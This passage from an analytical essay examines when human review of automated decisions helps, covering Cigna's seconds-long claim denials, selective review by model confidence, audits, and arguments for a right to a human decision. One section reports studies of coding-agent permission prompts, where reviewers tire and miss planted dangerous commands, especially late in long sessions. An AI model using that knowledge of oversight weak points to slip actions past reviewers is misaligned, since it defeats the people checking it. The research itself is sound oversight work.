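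An agency can compare the delay from review with the errors that review avoids. If review adds a day to each of 1,000 claims and the model is wrong 8 percent of the time, the clerk in the table avoids a net 21.6 errors, for a combined wait of about 46 days per error avoided. That may be acceptable if a typical error is a wrongful denial that takes two months to reverse. If the model is wrong 4 percent of the time, the combined wait is 1,250 days per error avoided, which is much harder to defend.

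### Who is harmed by waiting

The harm of delay depends on what happens to the person during the wait. Suppose a model recommends ending someone's benefits. If her payments continue until a clerk reviews the recommendation, the delay protects her, and the agency bears the cost of any payments she was not entitled to. If the agency stops the payments first, the same delay leaves her without rent money.

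A patient who needs approval for urgent treatment may get worse while her request waits for review, even if the reviewer eventually agrees with the model that the insurer should pay. Reviewing an approval can do little for her health unless the treatment is dangerous, because the main purpose of the review is to save the insurer money. A legislature could limit the harm by setting a deadline for review, or by requiring that a request be treated as approved if nobody reviews it in time.

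A rule that a person must review every decision treats these cases alike. At the benefits agency, it would delay both the first payment to someone who has just lost her job and the termination of someone else's benefits, but only the person losing benefits gains from the wait.

### Insurance denials signed in seconds

When reviewers have far more cases than time, they may sign off on decisions without examining the cases. In 2023, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software compared the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and marked mismatches for denial. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches, without seeing the patients' records, according to former employees. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022,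 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if each claim had taken five minutes.

Cigna called the press coverage a distortion. It said it used the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after the patient had received them, and that it automatically paid 94 percent of the claims involved. It described the software as simple code matching and said doctors could resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code.

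The speed of the reviews does not prove that the denials were wrong. If Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses was right and a claim's diagnosis was not on it, a doctor who spent an hour on the patient's file might still have denied the claim. But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim and never opens the file cannot find any information the software lacks. The doctor's signature then adds nothing, and the second premise fails even if every denial was correct.

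Slower review did not always work better. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the denial. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Appeals offer some evidence about accuracy. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a House committee took the high rate of successful appeals as a sign that Cigna was refusing claims it should have paid. However, people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so their success rate is weak evidence about the other denials. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal, so most wrongful denials would never have come to light.

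If the law had effectively required a doctor to read every file before a denial, Cigna might have gone back to paying claims without reviewing them, which would have helped patients without any human judgment. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost about the same, and Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay such claims without looking at them.

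Patients sued, partly because their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected the idea that an algorithm may make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court assumed that the patients' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and found that three of the plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PXDX. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still taking depositions in August 2026.

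### Permission requests from software agents

A coding agent, which writes and runs code, can require one person to make dozens or hundreds of small decisions a day. It may need permission before each command, since a wrong one could delete files or leak a password. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent.

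Such a high approval rate could mean that users approve requests without examining them, or that nearly all the requests are safe. If 2 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.8 percent of the commands. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe. It also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do not agree to everything. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. The approval rate alone does not show which of these explanations is correct.

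Planting errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default for many users, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

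Anthropic had an interest in this result. The testers may also have been less careful than real users, because their own projects were not at risk. The results don't include a false override rate for the testers. But they are strong evidence that people can approve requests without noticing an obvious danger, and that the problem gets worse as the number of requests grows.

These figures also show roughly how harmful a dangerous command must be to justify asking users about every command. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and reject 3 percent of all requests. They would reject about 220 harmless commands for every dangerous one they blocked. Some of those rejections would be reasonable, because a user may not want a safe command to run. Even if they were all mistakes, review could be worthwhile where a dangerous command might destroy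 a company's database and a needless rejection takes a minute. A stronger objection to mandatory review is that an automated check could prevent more of the harm with fewer interruptions.

Constant approval requests can also lead people to turn review off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user might not have known what she was approving.

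Fewer approval requests do not guarantee better review. Some of Yan's participants could set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting something, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. They blocked a smaller share of the agent's unauthorized behavior than people who reviewed every action, by about 20 percentage points. They had mostly set the agent to ask each time, and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorized actions it asked about. Yan assigned some of them to this group after random assignment had ended, but the result is still evidence against the idea that fatigue alone explains bad approvals.

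Checking also does not guarantee that a person will find the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Though highly confident, they often missed the defects because they either ran generic checks that could not reveal them or misread the evidence when they had it. A log of their activity would still have shown that a person reviewed the work. A longer review of the same kind would not have helped.

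## Choosing which cases a person must review

An agency can have a person review some cases and automate the rest. Under this approach, called selective review, a stated rule determines which cases the person reviews.

Under the most common rule, the agency automates a claim if the model's confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise sends it to a clerk. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on fast decision models, describes such rules by their coverage, which is the share of cases the agency automates, and their selective risk, which is the error rate among those cases. If the benefits agency automates 700 of 1,000 claims and the model gets 14 of them wrong, coverage is 70 percent and selective risk is 2 percent. A higher cut-off usually lowers both. But neither number measures how accurately the clerk decides the other 300 claims. If she does worse on them than the model would have, sending them to her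 adds errors.

### Comparing the person with the model

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky 2025, revised August 2026) gives a rule that takes the reviewer into account. Let x be a calibrated score, such as the probability that a claim is invalid, and let V(x) be the chance that a person who sees that score decides correctly. (V(x) is unrelated to V, the missing information in the section on what models lack.) An agency that followed the model would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. With a score of 0.7, it would deny the claim and be right 70 percent of the time. With a score of 0.2, it would pay and be right 80 percent of the time.

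The agency should automate a claim with score x when V(x) is lower than max(x, 1 − x), and delegate it to a person when V(x) is higher. To estimate V(x), it needs a record of decisions by people who saw the scores, along with the right answers. The agency does not need to know why people do well or badly at a given score, because V(x) already reflects what they know, how hard they work and how they misread the evidence.

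An ideal reasoner shown the score x could always follow it, so her accuracy V(x) would never be below max(x, 1 − x). If reviewers reasoned ideally and their time cost nothing, automation would never improve accuracy. It improves accuracy only because real reviewers override scores they should have followed.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the rule on people who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 Americans recruited online judged 30 statements each. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o had no internet access, but the participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

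Participants judged 73.5 percent of the statements correctly, and the model alone would have judged 73.3 percent correctly. These averages obscure large differences between scores.

For 100 statements with a score of 0.5, following the model gives 50 right answers, no better than a coin toss. Participants got 62 right (V(0.5) was 0.62), so the agency should delegate these statements to people.

For 100 statements with a score of 0.9, following the model gives 90 right answers. The paper plots V(0.9) without printing its value, but it prints V(0.57) as 0.64 and V(0.81) as 0.79. A straight line through those points puts V(0.9) at about 0.85, and the curve bends upward, so the true value may be a little higher. Participants would get roughly 85 to 87 right, so automation would avoid three to five mistakes.

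Participants did better than the model for scores between 0.33 and 0.69 and worse outside that range. They also spent about 40 percent less time on statements with a score of 1 than on those with a score of 0.5. This would have done no harm if they had followed the score on the easy statements, but they often relied on their own opinion. Twenty-nine percent of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how much weight participants gave the model's score would add only 0.1. Professionals may need different help. Moehring told Krass that the radiologists in the experiment described earlier judged their own evidence fairly accurately but gave too little weight to the AI's.

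In September 2024, a second stage tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides everything, without a score | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Person decides everything, with one of three broad scores | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Person decides everything, with the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
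| Selective review, without a score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Selective review, with the exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Selective review beat both full automation and review of everything. It also cut the average time people spent per statement, including the automated ones, from about 45 seconds to 20.

The predictions were close, though people without a score did somewhat better than expected, probably because the statements the model was sure about were also a little easier for people. V(x) assumes that only the score matters, which was not quite true.

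Whether to show people the score depends on whether some cases can be automated. When participants had to judge every statement, seeing the score raised their accuracy by 3.4 points. When they judged only the statements that selective automation left to them, seeing it made no detectable difference. An agency that can automate may do better to withhold the score on the claims it leaves to people, since uncertain scores made the radiologists less accurate.

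### Replacing the model with a better one

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They gave it web access, ran it on 5,000 of the statements, and combined its scores with the V(x) they had already measured:

| Outcome | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web access |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if a person decides everything, with the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
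| Accuracy with selective review | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to a person | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over full automation. Most of the statements delegated to people have scores near the edge of the range, where people are barely better than the model. Requiring a person to decide every statement would now lower accuracy by more than three points, whereas with GPT-4o it would have raised accuracy slightly.

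These are predictions, because nobody showed the new scores to participants, and they may be too favorable to people. The original participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so their searches often turned up new information. GPT-5.6 Sol can run the same searches, so its scores may already reflect what participants would find. However, it tended to round its probabilities, which makes its scores less informative.

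The statements are also unusually well suited to automation because the answer to each one is on Wikipedia. The result is a poor guide to disputed resignations, where the decisive fact may be something only a coworker can confirm.

### Dividing the work by confidence

The same approach has worked for rating AI output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. The AI rater judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that matched the most common one.

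The AI rater classified 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right on 71.3 percent and the AI on 60.5 percent. Using people's votes for those 280 and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences. An agency would also have to pay several clerks per claim to get the benefit of a majority vote.

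Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when raters could see the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict. When they saw the verdict with its reasoning or confidence, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. Part of the gain from showing evidence may have come from practice, because many of the raters had done the task before. In a later round with more experienced raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

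### Sending part of a case to a person

A clerk may need to examine only part of a claim. At the benefits agency, software could check the claimant's earnings while a clerk looks into why the claimant left her job.

In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of division using 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They split peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had language models score all ten. They then tried to predict the average score that human reviewers had given each paper, on a ten-point scale. The typical error was about 0.70 points using GPT-5-mini's scores alone, 0.481 using human judgments on all ten aspects, and 0.475 using the model's scores combined with human judgments on three aspects (evidence, originality and significance).

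The best aspects to send to people are those that matter to the final score and whose human ratings can't already be predicted from the model's scores. A large disagreement between the model and people is not enough, because a program can correct a consistent error. If a model always rates originality two points too high, the program can subtract two points. Choosing the aspects with the largest expected disagreement worked clearly worse than the best rule.

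Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract judgments on each aspect from existing full reviews. Because no reviewer did a partial review, they describe their results as a retrospective proxy that is probably optimistic. They also make no claim about time saved, since someone who judges only a paper's originality still has to read it. A benefits agency could save more time, because a clerk can ask an employer about a resignation without going through the payroll records.

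### Designing a model for the cases people hand over

In these systems, the agency's rule decides who handles a case. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) instead considers a person who decides which cases to hand to a model and does not check its answers. The paper shows that the best model for this job can perform worse overall than another model.

Their example is easiest to follow if the numbers are the correct weekly payments, in dollars, for 16 equally common kinds of claim. The clerk can see only the row a claim belongs to, and the model can see only the column:

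| What the clerk sees | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Type B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Type C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Type D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The clerk always pays $40 for type C claims, which is correct. For the other types, her best guess is the row's average of $12, which is usually far off, so she hands those claims to the model. A model built for all claims would pay the average of each column: $14, $12, $40 and $10. But this model never receives type C claims, and if its designer leaves them out, it pays $5.33, $2.67, $40 and $0, which is much closer to the correct amounts for the other types.

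The average squared error of the clerk and the model together falls from 54.5 with the first model to 5.3 with the second. If the second model had to decide every claim, its error would be about 268, compared with 202 for the first. An agency that picked the model with the best overall accuracy would therefore choose the first, even though the second produces less error when it works with the clerk.

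The specialized model is also riskier. If the agency later stops sending type C claims to clerks, perhaps to save money, the model will underpay most of them badly. The example also assumes that the clerk knows which types the model handles better. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best design is computationally intractable in general, even with full information. However, repeatedly adjusting the model to the cases people hand over often works well.

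### When confidence is a poor guide

Selective review by confidence depends on a score meaning the same thing for everyone. Suppose 1,000 claims have a score of 0.9 and 900 of them are invalid, so the score is calibrated. Seasonal workers made 100 of these claims, and only 63 of those are invalid. Their true probability is therefore 0.63, which is within the range where people did better than the model in the fact-checking experiment. Yet the agency would automatically deny all 1,000 claims, and seasonal workers, who made a tenth of them, would receive 37 of the 100 wrongful denials. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical AI, cites research in which the same problem made selective automation harmful for under-represented conditions, even though the models looked well calibrated overall.

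Calibration can also fail when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images by adding cloud or motion blur to the images. On clear images, the models' confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. As the images got worse, the gain from setting aside the least confident 10 percent shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models it became a loss. The models made more mistakes, but their confidence in those answers stayed high. A benefits agency could face a similar problem when a recession brings in claims from industries that rarely appeared in its old records.

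When people review only low-confidence outputs, they miss a model's confident errors, even if the model is fairly well calibrated. In the study by Jain and colleagues, more than half of the AI rater's mistakes (about 125 of 236) were on sentences with confidence above the cut-off, so no person reviewed them. Leaving those sentences to the AI was still better on average, because people would have introduced more errors than they corrected. But selecting cases by confidence does not guarantee that a person will see the worst mistakes.

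Missing information is harder to deal with than poor calibration. Suppose the 100 unusual claims come from people who quit over unsafe working conditions, and the model has only wages and dates. Its score of 0.9 is right for the group as a whole, and nothing in its data distinguishes these claimants from the others. The agency can check calibration for seasonal workers because it knows who they are, but it can't do so for people whose reason for quitting was never recorded.

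V(x) averages over everyone with the same score, so it does not solve this problem. A clerk who would wrongly change many of the 900 ordinary claims may do worse than the model overall, even if she is very good at the other 100.

Estimates of V(x) can also mislead an agency if they come from scores that have already been corrected. *AI Design Sufficient Statistics* (2025), an earlier version of the fact-checking paper, points out that people can no longer help by noticing wrong scores once the model's scores have been calibrated. Reviewers might therefore be more useful in an office with poorly calibrated scores than the experiment suggests.

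Finally, delegating a case can change how well a person handles it. *OmniMed-Jev* also cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when they learned that a model had abstained than when they had no model at all. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that there was little to find. An agency should therefore measure its clerks' accuracy on delegated claims under the conditions in which the clerks will receive those claims.

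### Audits and other triggers

Random audits are the most direct way to find errors in claims with high confidence scores. The agency sends a clerk a random sample of claims, regardless of their scores. If it automates 10,000 claims a month and audits 300, it should find about 6 errors when the error rate is 2 percent and about 18 when the rate rises to 6 percent. The audits also give the agency the correct answers it needs to recalibrate the scores. Because the same flaw in a model can affect thousands of claims, finding one error may allow the agency to correct many others.

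Audits protect few people directly, since no one examines 97 percent of the automated claims in this example. They can also miss problems in small groups. If 1 percent of claimants are seasonal workers, a random sample of 300 will include about three of them, so the agency should audit their claims at a higher rate. The clerk should judge each audited claim before she sees the model's answer, since automation bias may otherwise cause her to miss errors.

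The stakes of the decision are a second trigger for review. Comparing V(x) with max(x, 1 − x) treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an agency considers a wrongful denial four times as bad as a wrongful payment, it would deny only claims that score above 0.8, and deciding by the score alone has the greatest expected harm at that threshold. Review by a clerk may therefore be most useful for claims that score around 0.8, which a rule based only on accuracy might automate.

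Some matters may deserve human attention even when a statistical rule never selects them. In the peer-review study, the rule never sent ethics to a person, because fewer than 4 percent of reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that institutions decide in advance which aspects a person must always examine. Requiring a person to examine ethics added one human judgment per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

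The agency can also set a rule for claims unlike any in the model's past data. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, includes a fixed fallback for such cases when the system detects them. A benefits agency could use a clerk as the fallback. This helps only if the system can detect these claims, and given how the satellite models behaved, it should not rely on the model's own confidence to do so.

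Requiring review when facts are contested does the most to address missing information. Whatever the score, the agency could send a claim to a clerk whenever the claimant and the employer give different reasons for the job ending. This would catch many of the claims where a phone call could change the answer, and leave undisputed layoffs to the model. It would miss a claimant who doesn't realize that her reason for quitting matters. The agency could find more of these cases by asking every claimant who resigned about working conditions, or by having a language model look for remarks about working conditions and refer those claims to a clerk.

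Each trigger for human review adds to the clerks' workload, so the agency should check that reviewing the claims a trigger selects corrects more harm than it causes. For example, a dispute over a date that doesn't affect eligibility is not worth a week's delay.

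## Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on accuracy

Selective review sends a case to a person when she is likely to decide it better than the model. Other arguments for a human decision would hold even if the model made fewer errors than anyone. Suppose a model reads the record of each criminal trial and sets the sentence, and an error is any sentence that a panel of the best judges would reject after a month with the case. The model makes fewer errors than any judge, and judges who change its sentences add more errors than they remove. The law still requires a judge to sign each sentence before it takes effect, and she signs them all unread because her changes would, on balance, add errors.

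Many people would think the court had wronged the offender, even though this system's only flaw would be the time the judge spends signing if accuracy were all that mattered.

Suppose a taxpayer lists income of $21,400, $9,850 and $2,300 but writes the total as $32,550. The tax office's software corrects it to $33,550 and bills her $200 for the tax on the missing $1,000. Hardly anyone would say that the state owed her a person to do the addition. A good argument for a human judge should explain why a court case differs from this one.

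### Judging the case and not its class

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. The argument needs three premises: the state owes some people an assessment of their own case, a model can only apply to them what it learned from others, and a judge can do more than that. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly contrasts predictive algorithms, whose authority comes from facts about populations, with the law's tradition of carefully evaluating the individual.

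On this view, a court wrongs a burglar if it sets her sentence by using a model to work out what burglars like her usually deserve, even if the resulting 14 months is exactly what she deserves.

One objection is that judges generalize too. A judge who is lenient toward a remorseful burglar relies partly on what she has learned about remorse from other defendants. Huq (2020) adds in *A Right to a Human Decision* that a model can use facts about the individual, and that a judge may rely on statistics.

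One reply draws on an example that Huq adapts from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen was actually another color, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend should have her eyes checked, because her belief, unlike the owner's, depended on what the screen showed.

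A court that punishes someone because 90 percent of people like her are guilty would have punished her whatever she had done, so the punishment gives nobody a reason to obey the law. Huq regards this as the state's problem, since deterrence is the state's interest. But the person punished also has a complaint, because nothing she did could have changed the result.

This reply applies to decisions about what someone did and deserves, not to predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss court. Huq notes that most government uses of machine learning are predictions. The reply doesn't apply to the taxpayer either, because the software used only her own figures. It is also an objection to a kind of evidence, not to machines as such. A model that reads the trial record, and would have given a different sentence if the facts had been different, is more like the friend than the owner. Defenders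 of individual justice have to show that such a model is still only generalizing, in a way that an experienced judge is not, which is hard.

Either way, a judge who signs without reading has not assessed the burglar, so the signature adds nothing. Binns also warns that using human judgment unevenly can itself be unjust. Selective review by confidence has this problem because it gives personal attention to people whose scores are uncertain and none to people whose scores are extreme, although the state may owe both groups the same attention.

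### Reasons and responsibility

A second argument for human decisions is that a state owes anyone it punishes both reasons and a person who will answer for them. Daly writes in *Artificial Administration in Action* that a judge must base a sentence on a reasoned analysis of the offender, the offense and the public interest. A model cannot answer for such an analysis, because nobody can reprimand it or dismiss it in disgrace, so on this argument a person has to decide.

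AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada that resembles the thought experiment. An AI tool would read the transcript and evidence from an unemployment benefits hearing, analyze the claim and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. The plan was meant to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. That may be long enough to read a short ruling, but hardly a hearing transcript. A referee who reads only the draft can tell whether its reasoning is coherent, but not whether the claimant said what it attributes to her. The claimant would then receive reasons that were not the referee's own.

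Huq objects that governments often act without giving reasons. Police officers stop people on the street, trial judges rule on objections and the Supreme Court declines to hear cases, typically with no explanation. Where the state does need reasons, he thinks an automated decision can have them. The designers had reasons for choosing what the model should predict and which data it should learn from. They made these choices before knowing whom the model would affect, which guards against favoritism.

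But these are reasons for a policy, and they don't explain why the burglar got 14 months when her accomplice got 10. A language model could explain the difference, and its explanation might describe how the model chose the sentence about as faithfully as a judge's opinion describes how the judge chose it. So the duty to give reasons may not require a human decision.

Responsibility is harder to transfer to a machine, because someone has to be able to apologize, resign or face discipline if the reasons for a decision were bad. That person need not be the one who signs the decision, since the officials who chose the model had more control over the defendant's sentence than the judge did.

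The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a more precise test of whether people control an automated system. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarizes its two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and there must be people behind its behavior who can understand their role and bear responsibility for the consequences (tracing).

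Whether or not a judge signs its sentences, the sentencing model meets the tracking condition if, for example, it is more lenient toward someone who stole under threat because the threat makes her less to blame. The judge does not meet the tracing condition, because she has no idea why the model chose any of the sentences, but an official who tested the model and approved its use might. A signature is therefore not necessary for meeting the two conditions, and it does not guarantee that either is met.

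A signature can also direct blame at the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the system and the people who built or bought it.

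Crootof and colleagues describe an accident that fits this pattern. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and allowed the crew to transfer steering control without realizing it. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

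The sentencing judge could face similar blame because her signature is on every sentence that causes a scandal, although a recommendation may have shielded Kentucky's judges from criticism. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) lists four conditions for effective control: relevant information, an understanding of how the system works, a real possibility of contradicting it and the power to intervene. The judge has at most the last of these, and without the other three she has no basis for intervening.

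### A judge who could stand in the offender's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that only people who could one day face judgment should pass it. A juror who convicts a neighbor knows that another jury could someday convict her. They call this role-reversibility and think it makes judgment a form of self-rule. A model cannot go to prison, so it cannot change places with the offender, and they suggest that courts will be ready for machine judges when machines can also be defendants.

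*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) argues that role-reversibility, the ideal that judges could themselves be subject to the judgments they make, matters because of the ends it serves, and that courts with AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, if the aim is to prevent penalties that a judge would never accept for herself, citizens could vote on the model's sentencing rules, knowing that the rules would apply to them. It is also doubtful how far human judges meet the ideal. A well-paid judge who sentences a homeless man for stealing food is unlikely ever to be in his position.

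A later defense, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), argues that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. It treats mercy as central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. On this view, mercy is presumably a choice to spare someone what the rules prescribe. A model could give shorter sentences to offenders who are seriously ill, but those offenders would be getting what the rule prescribed.

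Huq argued that mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. But an offender could be entitled to a chance of mercy, just as someone who buys a lottery ticket is entitled to be in the draw but not to win. The value of that chance depends on how judges use their discretion. If they mostly show mercy to people who remind them of themselves, offenders might be better off without it.

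A judge is the right kind of person to pass judgment because she could one day be a defendant. But if she signs a decision without reading the case, she has not judged the defendant and cannot show mercy. The argument does not extend to correcting a taxpayer's sum, because a correction does not condemn the taxpayer and leaves no room for mercy.

### Being able to contest the decision

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A person might dispute the facts, claim that a rule doesn't fit her case or argue that the rule itself is wrong. Such challenges can correct errors, but they also make the state answer her, even if she loses.

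Huq tests this idea on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one person looked into it. Huq objects that people with bad cases will appeal too, and that reviewers cannot easily tell them from people like Taylor.

Suppose a model denies 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50 applicants, 30 appeal, along with 300 of the others. If the reviewer reverses 80 percent of the wrong denials she sees and 10 percent of the right ones, she corrects 24 errors and makes 30 new ones. Huq also expects wealth, education and social class to influence who appeals. He thinks new reasons will rarely change the outcome where the law fixes in advance which facts count, as a speed limit does.

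These are serious objections to appeals as a way of reducing errors. They are less persuasive against the claim that people should be able to question what the state does to them even if appeals don't reduce errors. That claim covers even the taxpayer, since the software may have misread a digit, but she needs only an accurate answer, which a second program could give her. The offender may want to argue that courts should ignore a conviction from when she was 15, and only someone with authority over the rule can accept that argument.

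A sentence is harder to contest when the judge has signed off on a model's recommendation without reading it. Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually focuses on the person operating the system and neglects whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it. An offender who thinks a judge weighed her case will look for flaws in the judge's reasoning, when she should be asking how the model used her record.

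### Huq's case against a general right

Huq considers accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision.

Part of Huq's case is that human judgment is noisy. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges then grew sharply. One study he cites found that a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. The weaker bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues became stricter after crimes that had nothing to do with the defendant. This noise is also a problem for the argument from individual justice, because a sentence that depends on which judge was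 available does not reflect the merits of the case.

Human judgment is also opaque. Judges may not know why they decided as they did, and nobody can rerun a judge's decision with one fact changed, as an auditor can with a model. Huq also does not accept that a human decision is always more dignified. Someone who applies for welfare may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and she may prefer a machine because it does not judge her.

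In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi reject the argument that human judgment is so flawed that machines would be an improvement. They say this argument overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Huq partly agrees. He thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, but he treats this as a technical limit, not as the basis of a right. He wrote in 2020, before language models could produce plausible moral and legal arguments, so that limit is less certain now.

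Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He means that the model should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry standards of performance, which is different from producing a calibrated score. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a response to Huq, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European version of the right has failed on every rationale from accuracy to dignity, and calls for other ways to protect human agency.

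Huq's objections succeed against a general right to a human decision, which would cover even the calculation of what a taxpayer owes. They are less convincing against a right that covers only decisions that blame someone and leave room for moral discretion. This narrower right would cover sentencing but not most welfare decisions.

### Dignity, friction and other roles

A legislature may want a person in the loop even where nobody has a right to one. The judge who signs unread fills only some of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list:

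| Role | What the person is there to do | Does the unread signature do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or a poor fit with the case | No |
| Resilience | Act as a backup or stop the system in an emergency | No |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | No |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | No, and it may mislead her |
| Accountability | Take liability or blame | Yes, perhaps unfairly |
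| Stand-in | Prove that someone has acted, or represent human values | Only as proof |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Barely |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Yes |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | No |

The delay caused by human review is usually a drawback, but sometimes the purpose of review is to limit how many decisions can be made. If judges must read the trial record before sentencing and each can read ten a day, a court with 20 judges can impose at most 200 sentences a day, however many the model produces. Huq gives the example of armed drones, where keeping a person involved might prevent a rapid growth in lethal strikes.

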